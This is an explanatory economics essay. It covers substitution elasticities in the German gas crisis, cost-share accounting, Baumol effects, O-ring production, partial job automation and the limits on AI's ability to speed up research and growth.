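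Business leaders expected far worse. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 percent. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) looks back on the debate, in which Moll and Schularick were among the forecasters, and traces much of the disagreement to σ, the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs. If gas has a 1 percent share and its supply falls by 20 percent, output also falls by 20 percent when σ is exactly zero, because every product needs gas in a fixed proportion. At σ = 0.05, which allows only a little substitution, output falls by 2.7 percent, and at σ = 1 it falls by 0.2 percent.

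Even if engineers at a single plant are right that they cannot replace gas, the whole economy has more options, because customers can buy the product elsewhere. It also has more options after a few months than on the first day. One German glassmaker switched its furnaces from gas to fuel oil, which it could hardly have done overnight.

Russia reduced gas deliveries to Germany in June 2022 and stopped sending gas through the main pipeline at the end of August. From July to the following March, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41 percent of its earlier consumption. It replaced most of this with gas from other countries and cut its gas use by about 20 percent, with industry using 26 percent less and households 17 percent less. GDP still grew by nearly 2 percent in 2022, though it shrank by 0.4 percent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

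Production in energy-intensive industries fell by almost 20 percent, but production in other industries fell only slightly. BASF made less ammonia in Germany and imported it from its plants abroad, including one in the United States. The feared chain of shortages, from gas to glass to bottles to medicines, did not happen. Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary of the retrospective, also credits government policy. Households and firms received payments based on their past gas use, so they still saved the full market price of any gas they did not burn.

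σ can be checked against spending on gas, which rose from about 1 percent of Germany's total spending to about 4 percent at its peak. In one calculation, the forecasters had assumed a fourfold rise and estimated a loss of about 1 percent, based on a 30 percent fall in gas imports and an average share of 3 percent. With σ at 0.05, a 20 percent cut would have pushed the gas share above 40 percent. A rise to 4 percent fits a σ of about 0.14, which is still very low but high enough to limit the loss to about half a percent of output. This estimate of σ is rough because many customers had contracts that delayed the price rise.

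Krebs objects that GDP after the cut-off has to be compared with what it would have been without the crisis. For that baseline he uses a spring 2022 forecast by five German research institutes, which expected a strong recovery from the pandemic. Output over the following year was 4.3 percent below the forecast, a bigger loss than in the first year of Covid-19. Krebs also notes that real wages (wages adjusted for inflation) fell by 4 percent in 2022, the largest drop since records began in 1950, while GDP grew.

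The fall in real wages is a good reason not to use GDP to judge how people fared. Germany's bill for net energy imports rose from €70 billion to €137 billion, an increase of about 2 percent of national income. GDP measures what a country produces, so it leaves out the loss from more expensive imports. Pay also rose more slowly than prices. In March 2022, forecasters accounted for more expensive imports by also estimating the loss in total national spending, but they had no way to predict how that loss would be split between wages and profits. Real wages ended up 3.4 percent below earlier forecasts, a smaller shortfall than that of output.

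The 4.3 percent figure is weaker evidence because it counts everything that went worse than expected after the invasion, including the effects of uncertainty about the war and higher interest rates, as damage from the energy crisis. Krebs replies that interest rates rose largely because of energy prices, and that the institutes' forecast already included some of the damage. If he is right, the predicted loss of 1 to 3 percent was too low. It was still much closer than 12 percent, since a loss that large would mean that Germany's economy would have grown by around 12 percent without the crisis.

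Krebs, who wrote one of the high estimates in 2022, says those estimates described a worst case with a severe gas shortage, which Germany avoided through policy and luck. The cut-off also came months later than the immediate stop the forecasters had analysed. Moll and colleagues calculate that if Russian gas had stopped on 1 April, Germany's gas stores would still have been about 25 percent full at the end of winter, instead of about 65 percent. Their calculation holds gas use and other supplies fixed, so it doesn't show how much the earlier stop would have cost the economy.

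Krebs cites an analysis by the research institutes that attributes two thirds of industry's gas saving to lower production and only one third to other fuels or better efficiency. This conflicts less with the retrospective than it seems to, because an economy can replace gas with imported products even when its plants do not. When BASF imports ammonia instead of making it, German production falls, but German farmers and factories still get their ammonia.

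In a comment published with the retrospective, James Hamilton, an economist who studies oil shocks, argues that Germany coped mainly because it passed on much less gas to its neighbours, so other countries shared the adjustment. He also objects that the simple formula assumes all workers and machines stay employed, which rules out a recession. After past oil shocks, people stopped buying large cars, and car workers lost their jobs. That may be why American GDP fell by 2.5 percent after the 1973–74 shock, several times the 0.61 percent that the corrected formula gives for the world over the whole decade. Oil also had about twice the share that gas has.

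### Losses are larger than gains

When tasks or inputs are complements, a loss does more harm than the cost share suggests, and an improvement does less good. Suppose a task has a 2 percent cost share, σ is 0.5, and AI makes the task ten times cheaper. A tenfold change is 2.30 in logarithms, so the simple formula gives 0.02 × 2.30, or a gain of 4.6 percent. The exact formula for two groups of tasks gives:

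(0.98 + 0.02 × 0.1^0.5)^(−2) = 1.028

The gain is 2.8 percent, and it would be only 4 percent even if the task became free. The simple formula predicts more than that because it keeps the task's weight at 2 percent, although the task's share of costs falls to 0.6 percent as it gets cheaper.

The table compares this improvement with an equally large setback. It shows changes in log output multiplied by 100, which are close to percentage changes except in the largest case.

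| The task becomes | Starting share only | Average of the shares before and after | Exact, if workers can move | Exact, if nobody can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ten times as productive | +4.6 | +3.0 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| a tenth as productive | −4.6 | −9.3 | −8.5 | −16.6 |

The setback reduces output by three times as much as the improvement raises it, or nine times as much if nobody can change jobs. Using the average cost share gives close to the exact answer for both the setback and the improvement.

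Baqaee and Farhi find that this asymmetry lowers average output. In their simulated economy, industries have good and bad shocks of similar size, and workers cannot move between industries. The asymmetry lowers average output by about 0.2 percent with yearly shocks and 1.3 percent with the larger shocks that build up over four years. They note that the effect is reversed among firms in the same industry, because customers can easily switch between them. If one retailer, or one company's AI model, gets much better than its rivals, people buy more of it, and the gain is larger than its share suggests.

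Whether task accounting overstates the gains depends on which of two versions of the formula economists use. Korinek and colleagues use logarithms, as in the 4.6 percent above. Acemoglu uses the fraction of cost saved, here 90 percent, which gives 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8 percent. Acemoglu's version is right if σ is 0, and the logarithmic version is right if σ is 1. For values in between, the gain lies between 1.8 and 4.7 percent, so economists could report both versions as a range whenever they expect large savings.

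### A share can fall because an input became abundant

Before people burned coal and oil on a large scale, most of their energy came from plants. Workers ate food, horses and oxen ate fodder, and households burned wood. Producing this took most of the land and much of the labour, and food alone usually took more than half of a poor family's spending. In normal years now, oil costs about 2 percent of world GDP and gas about 1 percent, according to Moll and colleagues. Energy is no less useful than it was, but it takes a smaller share because people now get far more of it for each hour of work.

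Scarcity can quickly raise a small cost share, as it did in the 1970s. Oil's share of world GDP quadrupled in seven years, then fell back to its original level by 1986.

An input's small share today is therefore a poor guide to how much it has contributed in the past. Suppose, for illustration, that energy once took half of all spending and then became 400 times cheaper, with σ at 0.5. Its share would fall to about 5 percent, and output would be 3.6 times as high. Applying today's 5 percent share to the whole improvement would give output only 1.33 times as high, while applying the original 50 percent would give 20 times. Using the average of the two shares gives 5.2 times, which is still too high because averaging is less accurate for changes this large.

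Price only partly explains a small cost share, since people also spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer, even if its price stays the same. Today's share is still the right weight for estimating the gain from the next small improvement.

The same applies to software, whose 2 percent share of GDP doesn't mean that it has added little so far or that the economy could manage without it.

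### AI's own share

Oil's share rose because oil became scarce, but AI's share of GDP may rise because AI is improving and taking over work that people did. Jackson and Kanik (2026) model this process in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*. Their model has an AI industry and an industry that makes everything else. In it, AI is a perfect substitute for some workers, such as translators and routine programmers, but building it takes workers whom other firms also want.

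In this model, AI at first costs more than the workers it could replace, so nobody uses it. Once it becomes good enough to compete, firms start to switch, and AI's share of GDP rises from zero. A 1 percent improvement in AI raises GDP by 1 percent times AI's current share, as in Hulten's theorem. Each 1 percent improvement therefore raises GDP by more than the last, until AI has taken over all the work it can do. In the main example, that work accounts for a third of GDP, so AI's share rises to a third and stays there.

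The averaging correction can be tested with the model's formula for AI's share, using the version of the example in which both kinds of worker help to build AI. Suppose AI has just come into use and accounts for 6 percent of GDP. If it then becomes 50 percent more productive, its share rises to 31 percent and GDP rises by 8.0 percent. Using the starting share gives a prediction of 2.6 percent, while using the average of the two shares gives 7.8 percent.

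The starting share is far too low here, whereas it was too high for the 2 percent task at σ = 0.5. The difference comes from σ, because AI in Jackson and Kanik's model is a perfect substitute for some workers.

The constant ceiling of one third also depends on Jackson and Kanik's assumption that σ is 1 between the work AI can do and all other work. If σ were 0.5, AI's cost share would rise while AI was replacing people, then fall as AI kept getting cheaper at the same tasks, as happened with energy. The share would keep rising only if AI also took over new tasks, but the model fixes the list of tasks AI can do. Market power would also slow AI's spread, because a single company that controlled AI would restrict supply to keep the price up.

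Task accounting avoids part of the problem because its weight is the cost of the work that AI speeds up or takes over, not the AI industry's sales. That cost includes the wages that firms save. But the weight also grows as AI takes over more tasks.

A small AI share in future national accounts could therefore mean either that firms have barely begun to use AI or that AI has become as cheap and common as electricity. In the first case, further improvements would add much more than economists would estimate from the share. In the second, they would add little, but a long outage could stop much of the economy. Economists could distinguish these cases by checking how much firms use AI and how far its price has fallen.

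## Baumol effects and O-ring production: how far the remaining tasks limit the whole

When energy became cheap and its share of spending fell, other things had to take a larger share, and many of these were services whose productivity grew slowly. William Baumol worked out the consequences in 1967. Suppose factories make 5 percent more per worker each year, while hospitals treat only 0.5 percent more patients per worker. As factories become more productive they can raise pay, and hospitals must raise it too or lose their staff. Treatment therefore gets more expensive each year compared with factory goods. If people keep buying it, it takes a rising share of their spending, and the economy's growth drifts towards the hospitals' 0.5 percent. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

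### Two sectors over fifty years

Suppose the two sectors start with equal shares of spending, σ is 0.5 and workers can change jobs freely. Total growth starts at the average of the two rates, 2.75 percent. After 50 years, factory workers are 11.5 times as productive as at the start and hospital workers 1.3 times, so factory goods cost a ninth of what they did relative to treatment. With σ at 0.5, spending on factory goods relative to treatment falls by the square root of nine, to a third. Factories then receive 25 percent of spending, and total growth is:

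0.25 × 5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.6 percent

Neither sector has slowed down. People have nearly six times as many factory goods as before and almost twice as much treatment, and half the factory workers have moved to hospitals. Overall growth is lower only because the fast sector has less weight. At σ = 0.9 the weights would hardly change, and growth would still be 2.5 percent after 50 years. At σ = 2 it would have risen to 4.5 percent.

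The same arithmetic gives the effect of a technology that speeds up only one of the sectors.

| Yearly productivity growth | Total growth at the start | Factories' share of spending after 50 years | Total growth after 50 years | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories 5%, hospitals 0.5% | 2.75% | 25% | 1.6% | 2.9 times |
| Factories 10%, hospitals 0.5% | 5.25% | 9% | 1.4% | 4.2 times |
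| Factories 5%, hospitals 1.5% | 3.25% | 30% | 2.5% | 4.1 times |

Five extra percentage points of productivity growth in factories raise output over 50 years about as much as one extra point in hospitals. A forecaster who held each sector's share fixed at its starting value would expect the factory gain to be five times as large. Much of AI's long-run effect on growth therefore depends on whether it speeds up work where productivity has so far grown slowly.

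### How large the effect has been

Baqaee and Farhi measured the Baumol effect in American data by adding up each industry's TFP growth, weighted by its share of sales. With each year's actual shares, TFP grew by 68 percent from 1948 to 2014. If the shares had stayed at their 1948 levels, it would have grown by about 87 percent. The shift towards industries with slow productivity growth therefore reduced TFP growth by 19 percentage points, which they round to 20, or roughly 0.2 points a year.

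Their comparison takes each industry's own productivity growth as given. It also counts every cause of the shift, including that richer people spend more on services even when prices don't change. So the 20 points are a good measure of the drag but weak evidence that σ is low.

In *Baumol's Diseases*, the economist William Nordhaus tested Baumol's predictions on American industries from 1948 to 2001. Where productivity stagnated, relative prices clearly rose and output fell behind that of other industries. Outside manufacturing, working hours tended to grow more slowly in industries with fast productivity growth. The rising share of stagnant industries lowered overall productivity growth.

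The size of Nordhaus's drag is less clear. Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor's *Productivity growth in Europe* gives it as slightly more than half a percentage point a year in one place and 0.05 points in another. Baqaee and Farhi's figure lies between the two, so half a point looks too high for total factor productivity and 0.05 too low. Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi's *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease* (2024) also concludes that the Baumol effect contributed substantially to the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth.

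European evidence for Baumol effects is mixed. Hennessy and colleagues studied 16 sectors in 16 countries from 1995 to 2020. Prices rose faster where productivity grew slowly, but the link was weak. When a sector's labour productivity grew one percentage point faster, its prices rose only about 0.18 percentage points less, or 0.52 points less when they combined all the countries. They found no drag on total productivity. Most sectors' shares of output barely changed, and the Baumol effect requires those shares to change.

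According to the Bundesbank's *Sectoral structural change and its impact on productivity growth*, the move from industry to services has contributed to weak productivity growth in the euro area. Manufacturing productivity has grown more slowly in the four largest euro economies over the past two decades, and because manufacturing is now a smaller share of the economy, each gain there adds less to overall productivity. Services have become less efficient in three of the four.

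The disagreement may be partly because the Bundesbank's data on sector shares go back to 1970, when industry was much larger. The Bundesbank also describes a slowdown within manufacturing, which is not a Baumol effect because it would lower growth even if every sector's share stayed the same.

Not all services improve slowly. Gaggl, Gorry and vom Lehn (2025), in *Structural Change in Production Networks and Economic Growth*, find that services that consumers buy or firms use up in production have become relatively more expensive, while services that go into new capital have become relatively cheaper. So the shift to services slows the growth of investment less than the growth of consumption.

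A drag of 0.2 points a year is modest, but it would grow quickly if AI widened the gap in productivity growth between sectors. A wider gap makes the sectors' shares shift faster, and each shift then reduces growth by more. At first, the drag is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so doubling the gap makes the drag about four times as large.

### One bad step

The Baumol effect works through spending on different products. O-ring production sets a separate limit within a single product, where one badly done step can spoil all the others. Kremer (1993) set out this theory in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*.

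Kremer defines the quality of a worker at a step, q, as the fraction of the product's full value that remains, on average, if that worker does the step. A q of 0.95 can mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product, or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. Leaving out machines and buildings, output from a product with n steps is:

output = output if every step is perfect × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In O-ring production, the qualities of the steps multiply, so ten steps at quality 0.9 produce 0.9^10, or 0.35, of the maximum output. Perfecting one step raises this to 0.39. Perfecting nine raises it to 0.9, which is the most the remaining step allows. The gain from perfecting a step grows as the others improve, from 0.04 for the first step perfected to 0.10 for the last.

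Small differences in quality therefore become large differences in output. Workers at quality 0.95 on all ten steps produce 0.60, which is 72 percent more than workers at 0.9. Kremer suggests this helps explain why incomes differ so much between countries. He cites a study of early twentieth-century textile mills in which one worker in New England did as much work as 2.3 workers in Germany and nearly 6 in Japan, India or China, using the same equipment.

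Kremer also assumes that firms can't substitute quantity for quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. A firm with nine excellent people loses the most from a careless tenth, so the best workers end up together. His evidence includes the fact that secretaries earn more at investment banks than at local law offices. He grants that each of his facts could have other causes, so they support O-ring production but don't show how common it is.

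In some production chains, people can catch a mistake before anyone wastes more work on the item. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands if the result was good enough. The most skilled workers in such chains take the late steps, where a mistake destroys the most value. Error-prone AI would fit best at the start, with a skilled person near the end.

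The Baumol effect and O-ring production need different remedies. Under the Baumol effect, a society that wants more hospital treatment can train more nurses, though this leaves fewer people for other work. In O-ring production, adding staff does not help a surgical team whose anaesthetist is careless. The Baumol effect also builds up over decades as spending shifts, while a badly done step in O-ring production does its full damage at once.

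O-ring production can even make an improvement worth more than its cost share. If ten equally paid people each do one step, raising one person's quality by 10 percent raises output by 10 percent, although that step accounts for only a tenth of the wage bill. Hulten's theorem does not capture this because it assumes constant returns to scale, while Kremer's production function has increasing returns to skill. But quality cannot go above 1, the level at which a step is done perfectly, so the extra gain is limited to work that people do badly now.

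### Jobs that AI does only in part

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a single worker who divides a fixed working day among several tasks. The task qualities multiply, and each rises with the time the worker spends on that task.

Suppose a lawyer spends four hours reviewing documents and four on strategy. If software takes over the review and does it equally well, strategy gets eight hours and is twice as good, so the value of the work doubles. Even if the software reviews documents only half as well as the lawyer did, the value doesn't fall. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through their model step by step. When machines take over k of n equal tasks, output rises if:

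machine's quality ÷ worker's old quality > ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

If a machine takes over five of a worker's ten tasks, it has to be more than half as good as the worker at them to raise output. If it takes over nine, it has to be more than 77 percent as good, because the worker has only one task left to spend the freed time on.

The weak point of the focus mechanism is its assumption that quality rises in proportion to time without limit. If machines matched the worker on five tasks out of ten, the worker could spend twice as long on each of the other five and do each twice as well. Because task qualities multiply, output would rise 32-fold. This is implausible because quality has a ceiling. A lawyer whose strategy is already 90 percent as good as the best possible can improve it by at most 11 percent with extra hours. The focus mechanism is therefore most plausible where people now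 rush their most important work.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasters cannot judge each task separately, because automating one changes the gain from automating the others. Firms may therefore adopt AI for several tasks at once after a period with little change, even if the technology improves smoothly. Partial automation can also raise pay, because the tasks left to the worker become more valuable. They argue that when tasks are complements, the usual exposure ratings, which add up the tasks AI can affect, will overstate how many workers AI displaces.

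Higher pay doesn't guarantee more jobs. In Imas's example, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then each can make ten. Nine workers lose their jobs if people want no more calculators than before, but the firm hires if cheaper calculators attract more than ten times as many buyers.

Jobs with few tasks are more at risk. A firm saves the whole wage if it automates a job's only remaining task, but still has to pay the worker if it automates one task of twenty. It would therefore spend much more on software that replaces the last task. Imas considers truck drivers and warehouse workers more vulnerable than management consultants, although consultants have higher AI exposure ratings.

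Jones gives radiologists as an example of partial automation. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, and they earn more. Jones says this is because they do much more than read scans. One occupation is weak evidence, and an ageing population could also have increased the demand for scans.

Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, adds that the effect on pay gets harder to predict once a firm can credibly threaten to automate the whole job. The remaining tasks may be worth more than before, but the worker has less bargaining power.

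These results suggest that task accounting may understate the gains from AI because it leaves out the improvement in the work that people keep. It may also overstate them because it counts savings on single tasks that firms may not bother to automate until they can automate several together.

### How low σ is

The Baumol effect and the bottlenecks in growth models both depend on σ, which economists rarely estimate directly for tasks, so the evidence comes from broader categories.

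| What can replace what | Estimated elasticity of substitution |
|---|---|
| Capital and labour | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Labour and the inputs a firm buys from other firms | 0.4 to 0.8, and in one study close to 0 |
| Different inputs that a firm buys | close to 0 |
| Products of different industries, for consumers | about 0.9 |
| Products of firms in the same industry | above 1 |

The range for capital and labour comes from Jones and Tonetti, who cite a review of many estimates with a mean of 0.3 and newer studies with values of 0.4 to 0.7. Baqaee and Farhi collected the other estimates. The two rows on bought-in inputs cover responses over a few years at most, and these tend to be smaller than responses over decades.

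Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour set an upper limit for σ, the elasticity between tasks. If wages rise by 10 percent while machines cost the same, people buy a little less of whatever needs a lot of labour, and σ measures this response. Firms also move some tasks from workers to machines. Estimates based on total capital and total labour include both responses, so they must be larger than σ.

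This argument makes σ above 1 unlikely, but it doesn't show how far below 1 σ is. Jones and Tonetti's baseline of 0.3 is the lowest of the estimates they cite, and a value of 0.6 would fit the highest. Their results depend on this choice and on averages over the whole economy, though some tasks are surely easier to replace than others.

They also cite evidence from computers. The share of American business income that went to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has fallen to 3.0 percent since 2000, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ is below 1, an input's share of income should fall when the input gets much cheaper.

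But the fall is smaller than a very low σ would produce. If computing had become ten times cheaper since 2000 relative to everything else, and computers had kept doing the same tasks, their share would have fallen to 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3 and 1.4 percent at σ = 0.5. A fall to 3.0 percent would need a σ of about 0.84. A larger price fall would put σ closer to 1.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, computers kept taking over new tasks, which held their share up. The rise in the late 1990s fits that explanation, because firms were finding many new uses for computers while prices fell. But this also means that the computer share cannot determine σ by itself, because it depends on both σ and the pace of automation.

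### Whether firms can reorganise around a bottleneck

Critics of the bottleneck argument doubt that a σ estimated from past data will hold in future, because firms may reorganise their work so that a slow task matters less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several neighbouring steps as one chain. A firm may then do better to let AI do a step that a person does better, because bringing in the person would break the chain and add two handovers. A small improvement in AI may allow much longer chains, so productivity gains are not proportional to improvements in AI quality.

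This theory explains how bottlenecks could loosen, but there is not yet evidence from firms on how much they do. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans 2026) gives a reason for caution. In its model, moving the boundaries between jobs greatly changes what people do but saves little cost, because firms had already drawn the boundaries sensibly. Larger savings in the model need a sudden change, such as merging two jobs into one.

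Coey argues that inventors will concentrate on the tasks that hold output back because the rewards are greatest there. He also expects AI to help people with the tasks they keep, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model either a person or a machine does each task alone.

Nordhaus's data count against the first of these arguments. Prices in the stagnant industries rose for half a century, which gave inventors a reason to improve them, yet those industries remained behind. AI may do better because it can do office work that earlier machines could not, though the OECD economists expect it to help much less in construction.

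### Whether people can move to the work that remains

In the simple formula, letting workers move raises the gain from free cognitive work from 18 to 78 percent, so the gain depends heavily on how quickly they move. Baqaee and Farhi's simulations provide evidence on the short run. Baqaee and Farhi compared how much industries' sales shares fluctuate in the data with two versions of their model. Over four years, the shares varied by 0.27 on their measure. The version in which workers stay in their industry also gave 0.27, while the version in which they move freely gave 0.18. The model ignores changes in consumer tastes, which could also have moved the shares.

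Over several decades, workers move between sectors. In all the advanced economies the Bundesbank studied, the share of working hours in services grew steadily as incomes rose. The larger gain is therefore a reasonable guide if the change takes a generation, and the smaller one if it takes four years.

Moving workers into the remaining tasks helps less against an O-ring bottleneck. Ten times as many kindergarten teachers would allow smaller classes. But if a building project fails because the few people who can check the wiring make mistakes, newcomers without that skill can help only indirectly, by taking over the electricians' other duties so that the electricians have more time for checking.

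### What happens once machines can do everything

Once machines can do every essential task, human work no longer limits growth. The dispute with Bayesian Investor, who expects this by about 2030, is therefore only about timing. Evidence from workplaces bears on that timing more directly than any estimate of σ.

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a test of a soldering robot in an electric motor factory. Without the robot, one operator ran a dipping machine, soldered the cables and inspected the finished motors, which took about 319 seconds per motor. With the robot, this stage took 160 to 176 seconds, so its output rose by 81 to 99 percent. But each motor needs 3,197 seconds of work in all, so the estimated gain in output for the whole process was only about 5 percent. If the stage had taken no time, the gain would have been 11 percent.

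In 324 operations, the robot twice failed to insert a cable. The operator found both faults during routine inspection and fixed each in about 47 seconds, which added roughly 0.5 percent to a run of just over five hours. A failure rate of 0.6 percent hardly matters when a person can fix the faults. If nobody did, a product that needed 10 such operations would be faulty 6 percent of the time, and one that needed 100 would be faulty 46 percent of the time. Automating a long process completely therefore takes far greater reliability than automating most of its steps.

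The test covered one robot in one factory, and Merali's finding that language models saved little time on office tasks with several steps came from models with limited access to other software, so neither result shows how long people will be needed. But they suggest that the last tasks to be automated will be checking and correcting, and that a forecast based on the share of steps AI can do will predict too early an end to the bottleneck.

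Even full automation would not end the Baumol effect, because whatever improves most slowly would still take a growing share of spending. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the limits on growth after 2030. Energy would restrain growth less than human labour does, because an economy that produces more can build more power stations but cannot quickly produce more people.

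## Whether AI speeds up research, and what that adds to growth

Bottlenecks also limit research, the largest source of growth that task accounting leaves out. In 2024 Acemoglu left out any "revolutionary effects by changing the process of science" because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within ten years.

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, they took less than three. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that solved professional research problems under expert direction. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). OpenAI's AI also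 refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

### From solved problems to higher output

A solved problem raises output only after someone checks the answer, turns it into a product or process, and gets firms to use it. So far, discovery has sped up mostly at the start of that sequence. METR (2026) compared the dates of past discoveries in several fields and found that by August 2026 the pace had clearly risen for mathematical results and for security flaws found in software. But it found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithm efficiency, including those for text compression, the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model. Language models had contributed to two of the seven. Better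 algorithms lower firms' computing costs directly, whereas most new theorems have no immediate use. The comparison predates the October results, so these findings may be out of date.

AI-generated ideas are easiest to check in mathematics, where a computer can often verify a proof. A new drug needs trials, and researchers have to make a new material to find out whether it works. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for people who fund science. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect the gains to differ by field and by stage of work. AI helps more in biology, which has plenty of data, than in physics, where few observations contradict current theory. It also helps more with design, as AlphaFold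 does by predicting protein shapes, than with choosing which questions to ask.

Then firms have to adopt the idea. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth stayed weak. Bloom and his co-authors attribute this to each researcher achieving less. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites contrary evidence from a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues, which uses more than four decades of data on American firms' research, patents and growth. The study found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that an idea adds about as much to a firm's growth as it used to. However, the growth common to all firms, whatever their ideas, fell. The essay suggests several possible causes, including slower spread of ideas from leading firms to others, slower growth of the labour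 force, and large firms using political influence to hold back competitors.

The essay concludes that a large increase in ideas from AI might not produce a boom. But if ideas still raise firms' growth as much as they did, more ideas should help, even if the shared drag on firms' growth remains. Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because firms can become more or less willing to apply for them.

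### A small cost share and a large return

The United States spends roughly 3 percent of GDP on research and development (R&D). Under the cost-share rule, if AI halved the cost of all R&D, the one-time saving would be 0.03 × 0.5, or 1.5 percent of GDP, and it would be at most 3 percent even if R&D became free.

This calculation values research at its cost. Hulten's theorem justifies that only if buyers pay the full value of what they get. Buyers of ideas often don't, because other firms can copy a discovery for far less than it cost to make. A growth model instead estimates what the extra research would achieve. If costs halve, the same budget buys twice as much research. With a return to research of one third, TFP then rises by about 10 percent after ten years and 26 percent in the long run, the same as if a country doubled its number of researchers. The ten-year gain is about 15 times Acemoglu's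 0.66 percent.

The growth model, however, attributes all TFP growth to research, which Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* disputes. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and TFP by 0.8 percent. Official statisticians attribute 0.2 percentage points of TFP growth to privately funded research, and Epoch AI estimates that public research contributed about as much. Research therefore explains half of TFP growth but only a fifth of labour productivity growth. The other four-fifths came from capital deepening, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. On these figures, doubling research would at first add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth.

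Epoch AI expects AI to affect growth mainly by automating ordinary work. A 1 percent increase in all labour raises output by about 0.6 percent, roughly five times as much as a 1 percent increase in research. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. A company that automates research captures only part of the benefit, so it has less reason to do it.

Research jobs may also be hard to automate. Epoch AI looked at 14 tasks in the official description of a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs. Epoch AI still thinks broad automation could make growth ten times faster than today, and grants that AI used only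 for research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

Comparing percentages makes research look less valuable than it is, because 1 percent more research labour is only a twentieth as many people as 1 percent more labour in general. If two thirds of research spending goes on labour, Epoch AI's figures imply that an extra worker in research eventually adds nearly three times as much to output as an extra worker elsewhere. If research explains all TFP growth, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, the ratio is nearly seven. Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger as a prediction of where firms will use AI than as a guide to where one more AI worker would add the most to output. Automating all other work could still add more in total, because there is so much more of it.

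### Bottlenecks inside research

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models how much AI can speed up research, using tools from the task-based growth models he helped develop with Aghion and Charles Jones. In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and many research tasks, and gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The pace of progress depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how good machines are at them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

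He bases the elasticity, σ, on earlier estimates from hundreds of scientific and technical fields. Tasks were complements in every field, and the median σ was about 0.5. These estimates come from how people of different ability combine in teams, so they are weaker evidence about combining people with machines.

For tasks that AI does perfectly and at no cost, the same formula applies as for free cognitive work when the people it replaces can move. At σ = 0.5, research speeds up by a factor of 1/s², where s is the share of the budget that went to all the other tasks. Roughly a third of research spending goes on equipment, buildings and materials, and two thirds on people. If everything machines now do in research became free, s would be two thirds and research would go 2.25 times as fast. But AI doesn't replace microscopes or particle accelerators. If it can do only half of the machines' work,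 s is five sixths and research goes 1.44 times as fast.

The table applies this rule to economic growth. The last two columns use Epoch AI's figures and assume that doubling research at first doubles the growth that comes from it, and that firms use the results immediately.

| Tasks AI does perfectly and for free | Share of budget on other tasks | Speed of research | Extra TFP growth if research causes 0.4 points now | Extra TFP growth if research causes all 0.8 points |
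|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do now | 5/6 | 1.44 times | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| All of what machines do now | 2/3 | 2.25 times | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| The same, and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| The same, and half of researchers' tasks | 1/3 | 9 times | 3.2 points | 6.4 points |

Automating 90 percent of researchers' tasks would make research 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. At σ = 0.5, even the most intelligent machines can't do that until they take over slightly more than half of researchers' tasks. Beyond that point, the productivity they need falls quickly as more tasks are automated. To reach the tenfold speed-up, machines would have to be 100 times as productive as they are now with 60 percent of tasks automated, but only ten times as productive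 with 80 percent automated.

He also argues from experience that bottlenecks are strong. AlphaFold greatly improved drug designers' performance at one important task, but drug development has not sped up much. This is his judgement, not a measurement, and new drugs take so long to develop that some of the effect may not have appeared yet.

The model predicts that AI's effect will vary widely by field. In pure mathematics and software design, thinking is nearly all of the work, so superhuman AI could multiply the speed of progress. In drug development and particle physics, where experiments take much of the time and money, the same AI would speed up progress only modestly. The acceleration METR found in mathematics fits this prediction, but the lack of acceleration in algorithms fits less well.

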